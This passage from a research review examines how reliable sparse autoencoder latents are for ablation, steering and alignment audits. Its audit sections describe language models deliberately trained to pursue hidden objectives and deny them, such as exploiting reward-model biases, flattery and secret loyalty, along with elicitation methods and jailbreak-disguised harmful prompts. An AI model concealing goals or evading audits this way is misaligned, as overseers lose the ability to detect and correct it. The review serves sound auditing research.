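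The passes are not due to chance. None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second SAE was trained with frozen random decoder vectors. When Li kept the trained SAEs but paired each latent with another latent's match, none of 4,608 pairs passed. Li also made copies of the SAEs that kept every decoder vector in place but moved the encoder vectors to other latents. Each latent then had a match with a decoder cosine of 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

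A single match could fail because the second SAE has split the latent into several, so Li also tried replacing the match with a group of up to eight latents and with a weighted sum of all the latents in the second SAE. In the third setting, the group raised the number of passes only from 1,790 to 1,795, and the weighted sum raised it to 1,852. Among the pairs that were not strong matches, the weighted sum passed in at most 11 cases per setting. Combinations helped much more in transferring whole graphs between seeds, but the score there included partial recovery, whereas here a replacement must meet the bound to pass.

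A latent that passes with its match from one other seed may still fail with its match from another. Of the 640 latents sampled in each of the three settings, 50, 211 and 368 passed with their matches in all four other SAEs. The count of 50 is from layer 6 of DINOv2, where only about one latent in thirteen had an effect that was reproducible across all five SAEs.

### The layer error

Running the later layers for every ablation is slow, so Li also compared what the two latents contribute at the layer where the SAE sits. If their activations on a token are $a$ and $b$, their contributions are $a\,d$ and $b\,d'$, and the squared distance between these is $a^2 + b^2 - 2abc$, where $c$ is the decoder cosine. Summing over all tokens and dividing by the sum of $a^2$ gives the layer error:

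$$\text{layer error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

$\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' activations across tokens, and $r$ is the overall size of the match's activations relative to the first latent's. In the three-token example, $c = 1$, $\rho \approx 0.25$ and $r \approx 0.81$, so the layer error is 1.25. Doing nothing would give an error of 1, so ablating B is a worse substitute for ablating A than doing nothing.

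A more typical good match might have $c = 0.95$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $r = 1$, which gives a layer error of $2 - 2 \times 0.855 = 0.29$. With the same bound of 0.25, the formula predicts that the ablation will fail to transfer, although the two directions are only 18 degrees apart. Adjusting the strength would not be enough, because the best value, $r = 0.855$, still gives 0.27. Steering with the same two decoder vectors at equal strength applies the same multiple to every token, so $\rho$ and $r$ are both 1 and the error is $2 - 2c = 0.10$, well within the bound.

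The formula also shows that the usual standard for a match is loose. At the best strength, the layer error is $1 - (c\rho)^2$, so a pair can meet the bound only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7 have a layer error of at least 0.51, even if they are always active together in the same proportion. About 75 percent of latents reappear at a threshold of 0.7 in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, but we can't conclude that the same share of ablations would transfer.

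The layer error wrongly predicted the outcome of the full test for 34, 23 and 34 of the 2,560 pairs in the three settings. A rule that required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71 was wrong for 57, 66 and 86. Li added the layer error after seeing the main results, but it kept its advantage on new images and on a second sample of latents. At layer 6 of DINOv2, it also takes about a hundredth as much compute per pair as the full test.

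Later layers can still amplify a difference that looks small at the SAE's layer. One pair had an error of 0.18 at that layer and 0.45 at the output, and it still failed on a third set of images. A researcher who plans to rely on a particular ablation therefore still needs to run the full test for that latent.

Gemma Scope's pass rate is hard to predict. Li developed the test at layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 latents, where 41 percent of pairs passed. Halving the width raised this to 70 percent, moving to layer 6 lowered it to 12 percent, and switching to SigLIP made almost no difference. If width has the same effect in language models, dictionaries with 16 thousand latents or more might do worse. But Li trained the SAEs on only 4,000 images, or about a million vectors for DINOv2, for about 80 epochs. Gemma Scope's SAEs might do better because they trained on far more data and have far fewer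 active latents per token than the 552 at layer 6 of DINOv2.

Li also wanted to find out whether latents that pass keep their meaning, but could not tell because too few latents could be named from the image annotations. More than nine in ten latents had no object category that covered at least half of their activation.

### Steering language models with public latents

Wu and colleagues' benchmark is the usual reference for how well public latents steer. It covers two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, the researchers steered the model while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so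 an answer that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

The simplest alternative in the benchmark is difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. This requires labelled examples (Wu and colleagues generated 144 per concept), whereas a public latent can be chosen by its label alone. Averaged over the four layers, latents scored 0.165, difference in means 0.239 and prompting 0.894. LoRA, a form of finetuning which trains a small number of added parameters, scored 0.615. ReFT-r1, a method Wu and colleagues introduced that learns one direction for both detecting and steering, scored 0.543. Choosing the latent that best detected the concept in the labelled examples, instead of the one with the right label, lowered the latents' average to 0.157.

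Arad and colleagues argue that this result reflects a poor choice of latents. They distinguish latents that mainly detect something in the input from those that promote particular words in the output. For example, latent 9508 at layer 8 is active on "primary", and strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. Latent 8827 at layer 22 promotes "hair", and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. To find latents of the second kind, they compute an output score, which measures how much steering with a latent on a neutral prompt raises the probability of the words it should promote.

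Arad and colleagues then repeated the benchmark on Gemma 2 9B and dropped latents with low output scores. The first five rows of the table come from Wu and colleagues and the last two from Arad and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latents | 0.191 | 0.140 |
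| SAE latents, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but much of it came before they filtered any latents. At layer 31, repeating the experiment raised the score from 0.140 to 0.387, and the filter added only 0.083. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge might explain the first increase. Both studies used the same latents and model, so a result can be hard to reproduce even with the same dictionary when the measure depends on a language model's ratings. The filter also leaves fewer concepts to steer, while the other methods are still scored on all the concepts. In a broader sample, even a much lower threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 percent of latents.

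Filtering latents by output score doesn't seem to help everywhere. *From Input to Output* (2026) compares this filter, on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with a new one in which a language model judges each latent from descriptions of its inputs and effects. Averaged across different numbers of latents kept, the new filter scored 30.5 percent higher than the output-score filter and 23.2 percent higher than no filter, so filtering by output score was about 6 percent worse than not filtering.

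Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels instead. They took Gemma Scope dictionaries of 131 thousand latents, matched the latents to tags that Stack Exchange users give their posts, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. On Gemma 2 9B, latents with these labels steered almost as well as LoRA had in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, but not as well as prompting. Latents with random Neuronpedia labels scored about as low as before.

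Some of this gain probably comes from easier concepts, since prompting also improved with the new labels, and the LoRA score comes from the original labels. But easier concepts can't account for all of it, because latents nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for whether the answer included the concept. Neither the sparsity of the dictionary nor the output score made much difference. A low score for a public latent may therefore reflect its label more than its direction.

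Steering with more latents does not reliably improve results. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) ranks latents in several ways and finds that adding more top-ranked latents does not consistently raise success under any of the rankings. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) steers PaliGemma 2, which takes both images and text, and reports a gain of 2.63 points on a spatial reasoning test from one latent's direction and 3.66 points from ten. A vector computed from contrasting examples at a single layer gained 8.96 points.

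### Steering again with another dictionary

All of the language-model results above come from released dictionaries, and none of the studies tests steering with a latent and then with its match from another seed. The closest experiment, in Kendiukhov (2026), *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, is on AION-1, a galaxy model whose inputs include an image and a map of where the survey detected an object. Shifting the map away from the galaxy makes the model's estimate of the galaxy's brightness collapse, although the image is unchanged. Kendiukhov tried to repair the estimate by adding to the model's activations a vector built from the latents that were much more active with the correct map than with the shifted one.

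Kendiukhov did this with 15 dictionaries, using three widths at three levels of sparsity, plus two extra seeds for each width at the middle sparsity. All the vectors had the same length. Those from the dictionaries restored 26 to 75 percent of the lost brightness, with a median of 52 percent. A random vector restored 13 percent, and the difference-in-means vector restored 64 percent, which was better than 13 of the 15 dictionaries.

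Three dictionaries that differed only in their seed, each with 2,048 latents and the same sparsity, restored 62.8, 63.9 and 45.5 percent. A researcher who had trained only the third would have reported that latents do much worse than difference in means, while either of the others would have suggested a near tie. Reconstruction error would not have identified the best dictionary, since the one with the lowest error restored only 53.5 percent. Kendiukhov chose latents afresh in each dictionary instead of matching them across dictionaries, so the experiment tests the whole procedure rather than a particular latent. That is still useful, because most people who steer with an SAE would choose latents in a similar way.

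Steering can also be much less sensitive to the dictionary. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) steers CLIP, a model of images and text, to classify images more accurately. CLIP's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point across a fourfold range of dictionary widths and an eightfold range of sparsities. However, accuracy over a whole dataset can stay the same even if individual latents change a lot.

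Researchers can also match latents by role instead of direction. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) tried this in four independently trained dictionaries. For one role, three of the four had a latent that passed every control. For another, only the original dictionary had one, and one dictionary had no candidate. The study read information from the latents but did not steer with them. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* did steer with latents, but it sampled them separately from each SAE. It reports that a penalty on the weights improved both agreement between seeds and steering success.

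A direct test of matched latents would also need a rule for deciding when two interventions are equally strong. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters even within one dictionary in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*. They changed a model's choice between "is" and "are" by setting a fixed group of 12 Llama Scope latents to their activations on a sentence with the other answer. They then recomputed all the activations with a different method, which altered the intervention slightly, and compared the results on 304 inputs.

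The original intervention switched the answer on 175 inputs. When Zhang and colleagues scaled the new one to the same total length, it failed to switch 11 of those answers and switched one other. When they scaled it to change the model's next-token probabilities by the same overall amount, the two interventions agreed on all 304 decisions. This second rule requires the model's output on the input being tested, so it is useful for diagnosis but not for choosing a strength in advance. In a small test on "himself" and "herself" with Gemma Scope, however, matching the length separately at each token came closest to the original effect.

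The missing experiment on a language model would take a latent with a known steering effect, find its match in a dictionary with another seed or width, add each direction at several strengths, and compare the effects. Li made this kind of comparison only for ablation, but points out that it would also work for steering. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an anonymous benchmark, still under review, that uses ablation and substitution to evaluate matches between seeds. The extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2 could be used to test both steering and ablation, as well as circuits. Tests across widths would also have to account for splitting and absorption.

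## Audits that read latents and their labels

An alignment audit searches a model for behaviour that its developers did not intend or do not know about. Steering and ablation studies start from an already chosen latent, but an auditor usually doesn't know which latent matters, or whether any does. An audit therefore depends heavily on the labels and on whether the dictionary has a latent for the behaviour.

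### How auditors find suspicious latents

Auditors with a particular concern can search the labels for it. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) wanted to find texts in which a model gets stuck in a loop. They searched the labels of a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B and found latent 30037, whose label describes a model stuck in a repetitive output loop. The search returned texts that repeated themselves, including a French one that kept repeating "de la peur", while an ordinary search by text similarity returned texts that discussed repetition.

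Auditors without a particular concern can give the model some prompts and list the latents that become active. The strongest ones are often uninformative because they are active on almost any text. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, therefore rank latents by a score adapted from document search:

$$\text{score} = \text{average activation} \times \log\frac{1}{d}$$

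The average covers chosen tokens of the prompt, and $d$ is how often the latent is active in general. A latent with an average activation of 10 that is active on one token in ten scores about 23. One with an average activation of 5 that is active on one token in 10,000 scores about 46, so it ranks higher despite its weaker activation.

An auditor can narrow the search further by comparing two sets of texts, such as two datasets or two chatbots' replies to the same prompts. The auditor runs both sets through the same model and SAE, works out the share of texts in each set in which each latent is active, and subtracts one share from the other. If a latent is active in 40 percent of one chatbot's replies and 5 percent of the other's, its label suggests how the chatbots differ. The auditor then reads the latent's top examples to check the label, and tests the suspected difference directly.

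### Models with planted secrets

To test how well audits work, researchers train a model to hide something and have others look for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Other teams, who did not know the objective, investigated the model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Several of them found the objective but relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

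SAEs at first seemed the best tool for part of this task. Marks, who worked on both the game and *Sparse Feature Circuits*, later wrote in an online discussion that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, was a good alternative. Marks concluded that training data are easier to understand without interpretability than the researchers had realised. The game is therefore good evidence that auditors can find a hidden objective, but weaker evidence that they need SAEs to do it.

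Cywiński and colleagues trained models to keep three kinds of secret. In one case, the chat version of Gemma 2 9B gave answers that suited a user of one gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. A smaller model then tried to guess the secret from what each audit method found. SAEs consistently improved its guesses, but two methods that need no access to the model's internals worked better. One supplies the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish. The other has the model write the user's next message, where its training to keep the secret may not apply. The smaller model had an easier task than most auditors because it knew what kind of secret to look for.

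In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test without such hints. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of investigations. The best tool, which had another model write many text openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target.

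This result covers only one way of using a dictionary. The SAE tool gave the agent the 50 strongest latents at each token of 50 generic prompts, leaving out tokens where the latents had no common theme. Generic prompts may not bring out a behaviour that appears only in certain contexts. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that even tools that produced accurate evidence often failed to help, because the agent used them too little, could not tell signal from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A patient human might therefore have learned more from the same latents.

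Some labels may have been missing as well. Jiang and colleagues used a dictionary from the company Goodfire for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, and found labels for only 61,521 of its 65,536 latents. They suggest the rest were missing because Goodfire had removed "a significant portion of harmful features". Sheshadri and colleagues also used Goodfire SAEs at layer 50 of that model. If they worked from the same labels, their agent lacked some of the labels an auditor would most want.

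### Comparing datasets

Jiang and colleagues used SAEs to study texts instead of the model that reads them. For this purpose, a latent only has to detect a property of the text reliably, whether or not the model uses the latent as a unit in its own computation. A single "reader" model can analyse text from any other model.

They first tested the method on differences they already knew. When they compared film descriptions of different genres, GPT-5 rated how well the top five latents matched the true genre, giving 1 for the same concept, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for replies written in different tones. They then compared Grok-4's replies with those of nine other models. The comparison suggested that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often, and a language model that checked the replies found a difference of 20 percentage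 points. The method cost between a half and an eighth as much as having a language model look for differences directly.

Jiang and colleagues' most convincing case concerns the training data of Tulu 3, a chat model built on Llama 3.1 8B. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX in the prompt tended to occur with latents for hope in the reply. They read the examples and found that many of the mathematical answers included the sentence "I hope it is correct", which explained the correlation. They then wrote new prompts to see what triggered the sentence. Tulu 3 produced it for problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes even for coding problems, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct never did. A language model that searched the same data had not found this correlation.

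The results were worse when Jiang and colleagues repeated their main tests with Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Neuronpedia's labels. The dictionary with 65 thousand latents recovered some of the known differences between datasets, and the one with 16 thousand recovered fewer. In another test, the researchers hid ten texts with odd combinations of properties, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The Llama dictionary found these combinations. The wider Gemma dictionary found some of them amid much more noise. The narrower one found none; it often lacked the necessary latents, and none of its labels contained "Croatian" or "Slavic".

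Width can't explain the whole difference between Llama and Gemma, because the Llama dictionary also had about 65 thousand latents. Llama 3.3 70B is a far larger model with chat training, and its SAE was trained on conversations. The two Gemma dictionaries are easier to compare, since they describe the same model. An auditor who used only the narrower one might have concluded that the texts contained nothing unusual.

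### Detecting harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran the test that did most to dampen enthusiasm for SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful requests, even when a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards) disguises them. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources with different jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to find synonyms for the key words in a dangerous question.

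The standard method is a linear probe, which learns a weight for every coordinate of the activation. The researchers compared it with probes that used only one or a few latents. They expected those probes to generalise better, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

The linear probe generalized better than the probes on SAE latents. The measure was AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on training data and over 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe on a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes on around 20 latents fitted it well but did noticeably worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

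Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, which gives the probe everything the dictionary captures. With Gemma Scope, this probe scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than a probe on the original activation, so the dictionary had lost some relevant information. The rest was spread over many latents, either because the SAE had not learned the right concepts cleanly or because harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts.

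Marks objected that the experiment tests a different claim, that classifiers generalise better if they depend on only a few concepts. Even a perfect dictionary might fail such a test. Marks thinks a fairer test would let a person use the labels to choose which latents a classifier may use, as in the experiment on professors and nurses described earlier. A member of the DeepMind team replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggests that the SAEs did not find the right concept. Both points can be true, but in either case an auditor who relied on the best single latent would have missed harmful prompts that the model's activations distinguish almost perfectly.

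In the same project, examining a latent did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. In an early version of the data, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts appeared to respond to question marks. The researchers looked at the prompts, found that only the harmless set contained questions, and corrected the data before training the final probes. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without SAEs expose such accidental patterns about as well.

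These results were one reason Google DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues also cite other groups' negative results on probing, steering and making models forget knowledge, along with known flaws such as absorption and low sensitivity. They found few cases where SAEs beat strong alternatives, and considered most of those somewhat niche or contrived. They suspect that the field has invested too much in SAEs, but still recommend them for exploring unexplained behaviour, where the auditor needs ideas about what to test.

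### When no suspicious latent is active

An auditor can confirm a positive finding without the dictionary. In the Tulu 3 case, the hypothesis came from the latents, and the model's replies to new prompts confirmed it. The finding would stand even if no other SAE had a latent for hope. A misleading latent wastes the auditor's time, but a direct test of the model's behaviour should expose the mistake.

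Confirming that a model has no hidden behaviour is much harder. Suppose an auditor looks for deception and finds no active latent with a relevant label. To conclude that the model isn't deceptive, the auditor has to assume that the prompts would have brought out any deception, that the dictionary has a latent for it, that this latent would have been active, and that the auditor would have recognized it from its label. The second assumption failed for Croatian, which had no latent in the narrow Gemma dictionary, and the third failed for some latents in the sensitivity tests described earlier.

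SAEs may be especially likely to miss rare concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created activations from 3,200 known features, some of which occurred far more often than others. They gave each SAE the correct width and L0. JumpReLU SAEs (the type in Gemma Scope) and two other types explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them frequent ones. TopK SAEs recovered 43 percent. The test is harsh because about 20 features were active at a time in only 100 dimensions, while Gemma 2 2B has 2,304. Still, it shows that a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a complete dictionary.

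The best reply is that an auditor doesn't need a complete dictionary, only an estimate of how often the audit would catch a hidden behaviour. Let $p$ be the probability of such a behaviour before the audit and $s$ the probability that the audit would find it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, then after a clean result

$$P(\text{hidden behaviour}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose the prior probability $p$ of a hidden behaviour is 20 percent, and each of the auditor's four assumptions holds with a probability of 80 percent, independently of the others. The probability that the audit finds the behaviour if it exists is then $s = 0.8^4 \approx 0.41$, and a clean audit lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour from 20 to about 13 percent. With $s = 0.9$, it would fall to about 2 percent. A clean result from an incomplete dictionary is therefore still evidence, and it is stronger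 when $s$ is higher. AuditBench makes it possible to estimate $s$ by planting behaviours in models and counting how many the audit finds.

This reply works only if the planted behaviours resemble the real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues found that success depended heavily on how they had trained the target model. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6 percent of investigations when the target had learned its behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. Most of the tool's advantage disappeared when the target had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger kind. Nobody knows which of these cases an accidental behaviour would resemble, so an estimate of $s$ from planted behaviours could be far too high.

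Marks offers another defence, which doesn't depend on a complete list of features. Many people valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", which needs the complete list that Elhage and colleagues hoped for, and Marks agrees that they have reason to be disappointed. But Marks doubts that exhaustive interpretability is worth much more than approximate interpretability, and thinks only about 35 percent of interpretability's expected value comes from discovering unexpected problems. Marks thinks more of the value comes from controlling a known concept when no data isolate it.

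If the auditor already knows what to look for and has labelled examples, a linear probe gives a stronger negative result than a label search. In DeepMind's test, the probe could detect harmful intent when single latents could not. But an auditor can't train a probe for behaviour that nobody has thought of, because there are no labelled examples of it.

### How far to trust the labels

A good detection score doesn't show that the model has learned the concept in the label, as the earlier results from SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights suggested. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model labeled 100 latents from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether the marked tokens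 in a text activated the latent.

For the larger models, labels for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained models, but the difference was greater for the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced the input with fresh noise at each occurrence of a token, so that repeated tokens no longer shared a vector. The scores then fell almost to chance. This supports the earlier suggestion that a random network still passes on information about its tokens.

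However, latents in the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while those in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues argue that average label scores can't show whether SAEs find anything real in trained models. A latent that responds only to the word "bomb" is therefore much weaker evidence for an auditor than one that responds to plans for violence described in many different words, even if both labels have the same score.

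Korznikov and colleagues ran a related test on a trained model, Gemma 2 2B. They kept each decoder vector close to its random starting direction throughout training, with a cosine of at least 0.8. Labels for these SAEs had an average accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. The constraint still lets a vector turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to its starting one. When the researchers froze the encoder vectors completely, only about 30 percent of latents had labels that scored above 0.7. Training evidently improves the labels, but a high average score isn't enough to show that the SAE has learned the model's own concepts.

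An average label score can also be misleading about the latents an auditor meets most often. Smith and colleagues give the extreme example of an SAE in which most latents each respond to a specific pair of words and a few unreadable latents handle everything else. Its average score would be excellent, even though most of the latents active on a typical text would be unreadable. They recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent by how often it is active.

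A latent with a good label can also be missing from another dictionary, as the one for Supreme Court citations was. Paulo and Belrose found that latents shared by more seeds had better labels on average, but many latents that appeared in only one SAE also had high scores.

A label may also fail on text unlike the examples used to write it. Karne tested this in June 2026 with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, so software can change the script without changing the words. Karne selected Gemma 3 27B latents whose labels described a topic or meaning and that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation. The table shows how often these latents were inactive on another version of the same sentence.

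| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original translation | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, latents failed to activate on the Serbian versions about four times as often as on reworded English. They also failed 1.35 times as often on Cyrillic script as on Latin script, although the words were identical. For example, a latent labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on the other versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. These failures were most common in the forms of text that are probably rarest in the training data. Labels from two different language models gave almost the same results, so better wording alone would not have solved the problem.

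The latents still carry meaning across languages. The sets of latents active on an English sentence and its reworded Russian translation had an average overlap of 0.39, where 1 means identical sets, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Karne found a similar overall pattern with Llama Scope, but tested the labels only on Gemma Scope 2.

The miss rates may be higher than an auditor would see in practice. Karne counted a latent as active only if it was active on the sentence's last token, so a latent that was active only on "skier" earlier in the sentence would count as a miss. The SAEs also had an L0 of only 10 to 20, and Tian and colleagues found that latents miss fewer similar passages when L0 is higher. Neither point explains why latents miss more in Cyrillic than in Latin script, since Karne treated both scripts the same way. An auditor who uses a deception latent to search Serbian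 text would therefore need to test it on Serbian examples first, because nothing in its label indicates that it might fail there.

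## Ways to make results depend less on one dictionary

Developers can change the training method so that different seeds give more similar dictionaries, or they can train several dictionaries and keep the latents that recur. A researcher who has to work with existing dictionaries can instead test a claim on a second one, or state it in a form that doesn't depend on how one dictionary divides the activation space.

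### Training methods that raise agreement

*Aligned Training* starts from the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors. In ordinary SAEs, this number clusters around two values, one near 1 and one near 0. Latents with higher values tended to have closer matches in another SAE (a correlation of 0.65) and slightly better labels (0.32). *Aligned Training* therefore forces the product to be exactly 1 for every latent, by computing the encoder vector as

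$$e_i = z_i + \frac{1 - z_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}\, d_i$$

Here $z_i$ is a vector that training can change freely, and the second term adds as much of the decoder vector as the constraint requires. If $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $z = (1, 0)$, their dot product is 0.6, so the formula adds $0.4d$ and gives $e = (1.24, 0.32)$. With zero biases, this latent has an activation of 1 when the input is its own decoder vector.

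On Gemma 2 2B, with 65 thousand latents, two aligned TopK runs were more alike than two ordinary ones throughout training. Reconstruction also improved, and in small ReLU SAEs the share of dead latents fell from about 20 percent to almost none. The method adds no settings to tune and almost no computation. But it removes only one kind of freedom in what a run can learn. In the earlier example of two dictionaries that divide the same three-dimensional space differently, the encoder vectors could equal the decoder vectors in both, so the constraint would rule out neither.

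A simpler method adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tried this with TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. The share of live latents with a strict match across seeds in both encoder and decoder rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent, but about 90 percent of the latents died. At the lowest sparsity setting, 1,699 of 16,384 survived, so the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to only about 600.

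The gain in steering is also smaller if latents without a valid label count as failures. Among latents with a valid label, the success rate rose from 6.3 percent for the ordinary SAE to 13.0 percent for the regularised one. All 300 latents sampled from the ordinary SAE had a valid label, but only 185 of the 300 from the regularised SAE did. Counting the other 115 as failures lowers the regularised SAE's rate to 8 percent. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, in which case an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents might do as well, but they did not test this.

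*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) extends the Matryoshka method. Matryoshka training measures reconstruction error at a handful of widths, so it doesn't fix the order of latents between two of those widths. Wang and colleagues treat every position in the list of latents as a possible width, which gives each latent its own rank.

The ordered loss can break ties that the ordinary loss leaves. In the three-dimensional example, both dictionaries reconstruct the activation $(2, 2, 1)$ exactly with three latents. Adding the squared errors after one, two and three latents, with the largest contributions first, gives $5 + 1 + 0 = 6$ for the coordinate axes and about $3.6 + 1.8 + 0 = 5.3$ for the other dictionary. The ordered loss is lower on this activation for the second dictionary because that dictionary's first latent captures more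 of the activation, whether or not the language model uses that direction. Two runs might then learn the same dictionary because of the ordering rule.

On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents and nine seeds, matched latents had similar ranks across runs, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for Matryoshka SAEs with fixed widths. The early latents were also more alike across seeds than in the Matryoshka SAEs, but the later ones were less alike, and average similarity over the whole dictionary was lower. Wang and colleagues also report that reconstruction was slightly worse and training took more compute.

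*Beyond SAEs* removes the encoder. For each activation, its method searches for the latent activations that minimise

$$\tfrac12 \lVert x - W_{\text{dec}}\,a - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1, \qquad a \ge 0$$

It then recomputes the activations of the selected latents without the penalty, which shrinks them. In the report's first worked example, where $x = (2, 2)$, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.4$ selects latents 1 and 3 with activations of 0.25 and 2.25. Recomputing raises these to 0.5 and 2.5, which reconstruct $x$ exactly. The dictionary is updated only after this search, so an encoder's errors no longer affect its training.

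Synthetic data support the idea that these mistakes matter. A ReLU SAE learned the true directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, but its encoder's activations correlated with the true ones at only 0.83. Using search instead of the encoder to find the activations, with the same dictionary, raised the correlation to 0.98.

On four vision and language models, matched latents from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 and an average activation correlation of 0.78. These figures are 18 and 36 percent higher than the average of six kinds of SAE, and 2 and 13 percent higher than the best of the six on each measure. The main improvement is therefore in when the latents are active, which matters more for ablation than for steering.

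A test in *Beyond SAEs* also shows that a dictionary can score well on agreement without being more useful. Removing a term that discourages similar latents from being active together raised the average cosine on CLIP from 0.78 to 0.85, but it also raised the number of near-duplicates among the 12,288 latents from one to 5,564.

The method takes more computation because it runs a repeated search for every token instead of a single pass through an encoder. Circuit tracing would also need a new way to calculate edges, because the usual formula relies on encoder vectors. All four models have activations of only 768 dimensions, so the results may not extend to models as large as those in the released suites.

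### Archetypal SAEs and shared starting points

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, constrain the decoder vectors more directly. They group a sample of activations into clusters and require each decoder vector to be a weighted average of the cluster centres:

$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, c_j, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

A relaxed version lets each vector move a limited distance from such an average. The constraint keeps latents close to real data. On pictures of rabbits, the relaxed version found separate latents for ears, faces and paws. Fel and colleagues reported that archetypal dictionaries from different runs were much more alike than ordinary ones.

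Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, object that these dictionaries agree because they start out identical. Every run initialises its decoder vectors to the same cluster centres, although the runs differ in their encoder weights and in the order of the data.

To separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point, Brzozowski and Chung initialised ordinary TopK SAEs with the same cluster centres. They tested this on Fel and colleagues' rabbit pictures and on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. In the table, distance is one minus the average cosine similarity between matched latents, so lower numbers mean closer agreement.

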